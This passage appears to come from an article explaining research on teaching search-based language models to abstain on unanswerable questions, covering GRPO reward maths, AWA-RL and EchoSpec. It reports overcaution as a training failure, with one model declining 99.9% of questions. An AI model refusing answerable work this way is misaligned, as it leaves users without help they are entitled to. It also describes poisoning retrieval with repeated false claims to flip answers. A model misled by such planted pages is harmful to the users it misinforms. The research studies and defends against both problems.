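One remedy is to include unanswerable questions in the training. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this with the same model in *To Answer or to Abstain*, with erratic results. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, one version declined 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 47.2% for a version trained without them. Another version, which had first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model, declined only 1.8%, so the unanswerable questions seem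 to have barely affected it.

A fixed reward for abstaining was no easier to control. When a correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0.05, a model without the example searches learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions.

Yang and colleagues' mathematics may explain why such a small reward could have such a large effect. Both studies use forms of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model tries each question several times and learns from how each attempt scores relative to the others. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

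Suppose that three of four attempts are wrong and score −k, and the fourth abstains and scores 0. The average is −0.75k and the standard deviation is about 0.43k. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an adjusted score of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Because k cancels out, a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 4. The adjusted scores are also the same if wrong answers score 0 and abstaining scores 0.05. On questions that a model never gets right, even a tiny reward for abstaining therefore pushes it strongly towards declining.

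Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the average but do not divide by the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues instead make the reward for abstaining depend on the question, in a method they call AWA-RL. They first measure p, the share of attempts at a question that an ordinary version of the model gets right. The reward for abstaining starts at

1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting that makes the model bolder as it gets smaller. They also adjust the reward during training if the model declines too often or too rarely. In the best run, γ was 0.2. Abstaining then started at about 0.45 points for a question that the model got right 5% of the time, and 0.02 points for one that it got right 90% of the time.

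With this reward, 66.2% of the answers the model gave were correct, up from 55.9%. It declined 19.2% of the questions, and the share of all questions it got right fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. But when Yang and colleagues ran the released AWA-RL model in their own tests, it never abstained on questions with deleted evidence. They allowed it fewer searches and fewer passages per search, and the released model may differ from the one in the best run.

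Yang and colleagues' own system, EchoSpec, learns from altered versions of Wikipedia. The researchers delete the evidence for an answer from some versions and give the model a point for abstaining. In others, they leave the evidence in place but add up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim. A wrong answer loses only 0.1 points, so on an answerable question, the model scores better on average by answering than by abstaining if its answer has more than about a 9% chance of being right.

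After this training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of the same questions with the evidence intact. The gap of about ten points is disappointing because it means most of the abstentions had little to do with whether the evidence existed. Llama 3.1 8B did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0%.

EchoSpec had a clearer effect on how the model handled false pages. Eight copies of a false claim made the untrained Qwen model switch to the false answer on 58.8% of the questions it had previously got right. After training, the rate was 28.9%, largely because the model had learned to keep searching until it found the original source.

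An invented name has no original source, so several planted pages about Storyhouse would repeat a false claim with no true page to contradict them. Yang and colleagues tested ten versions of the collection, but none combined copies of a false claim with deleted evidence.
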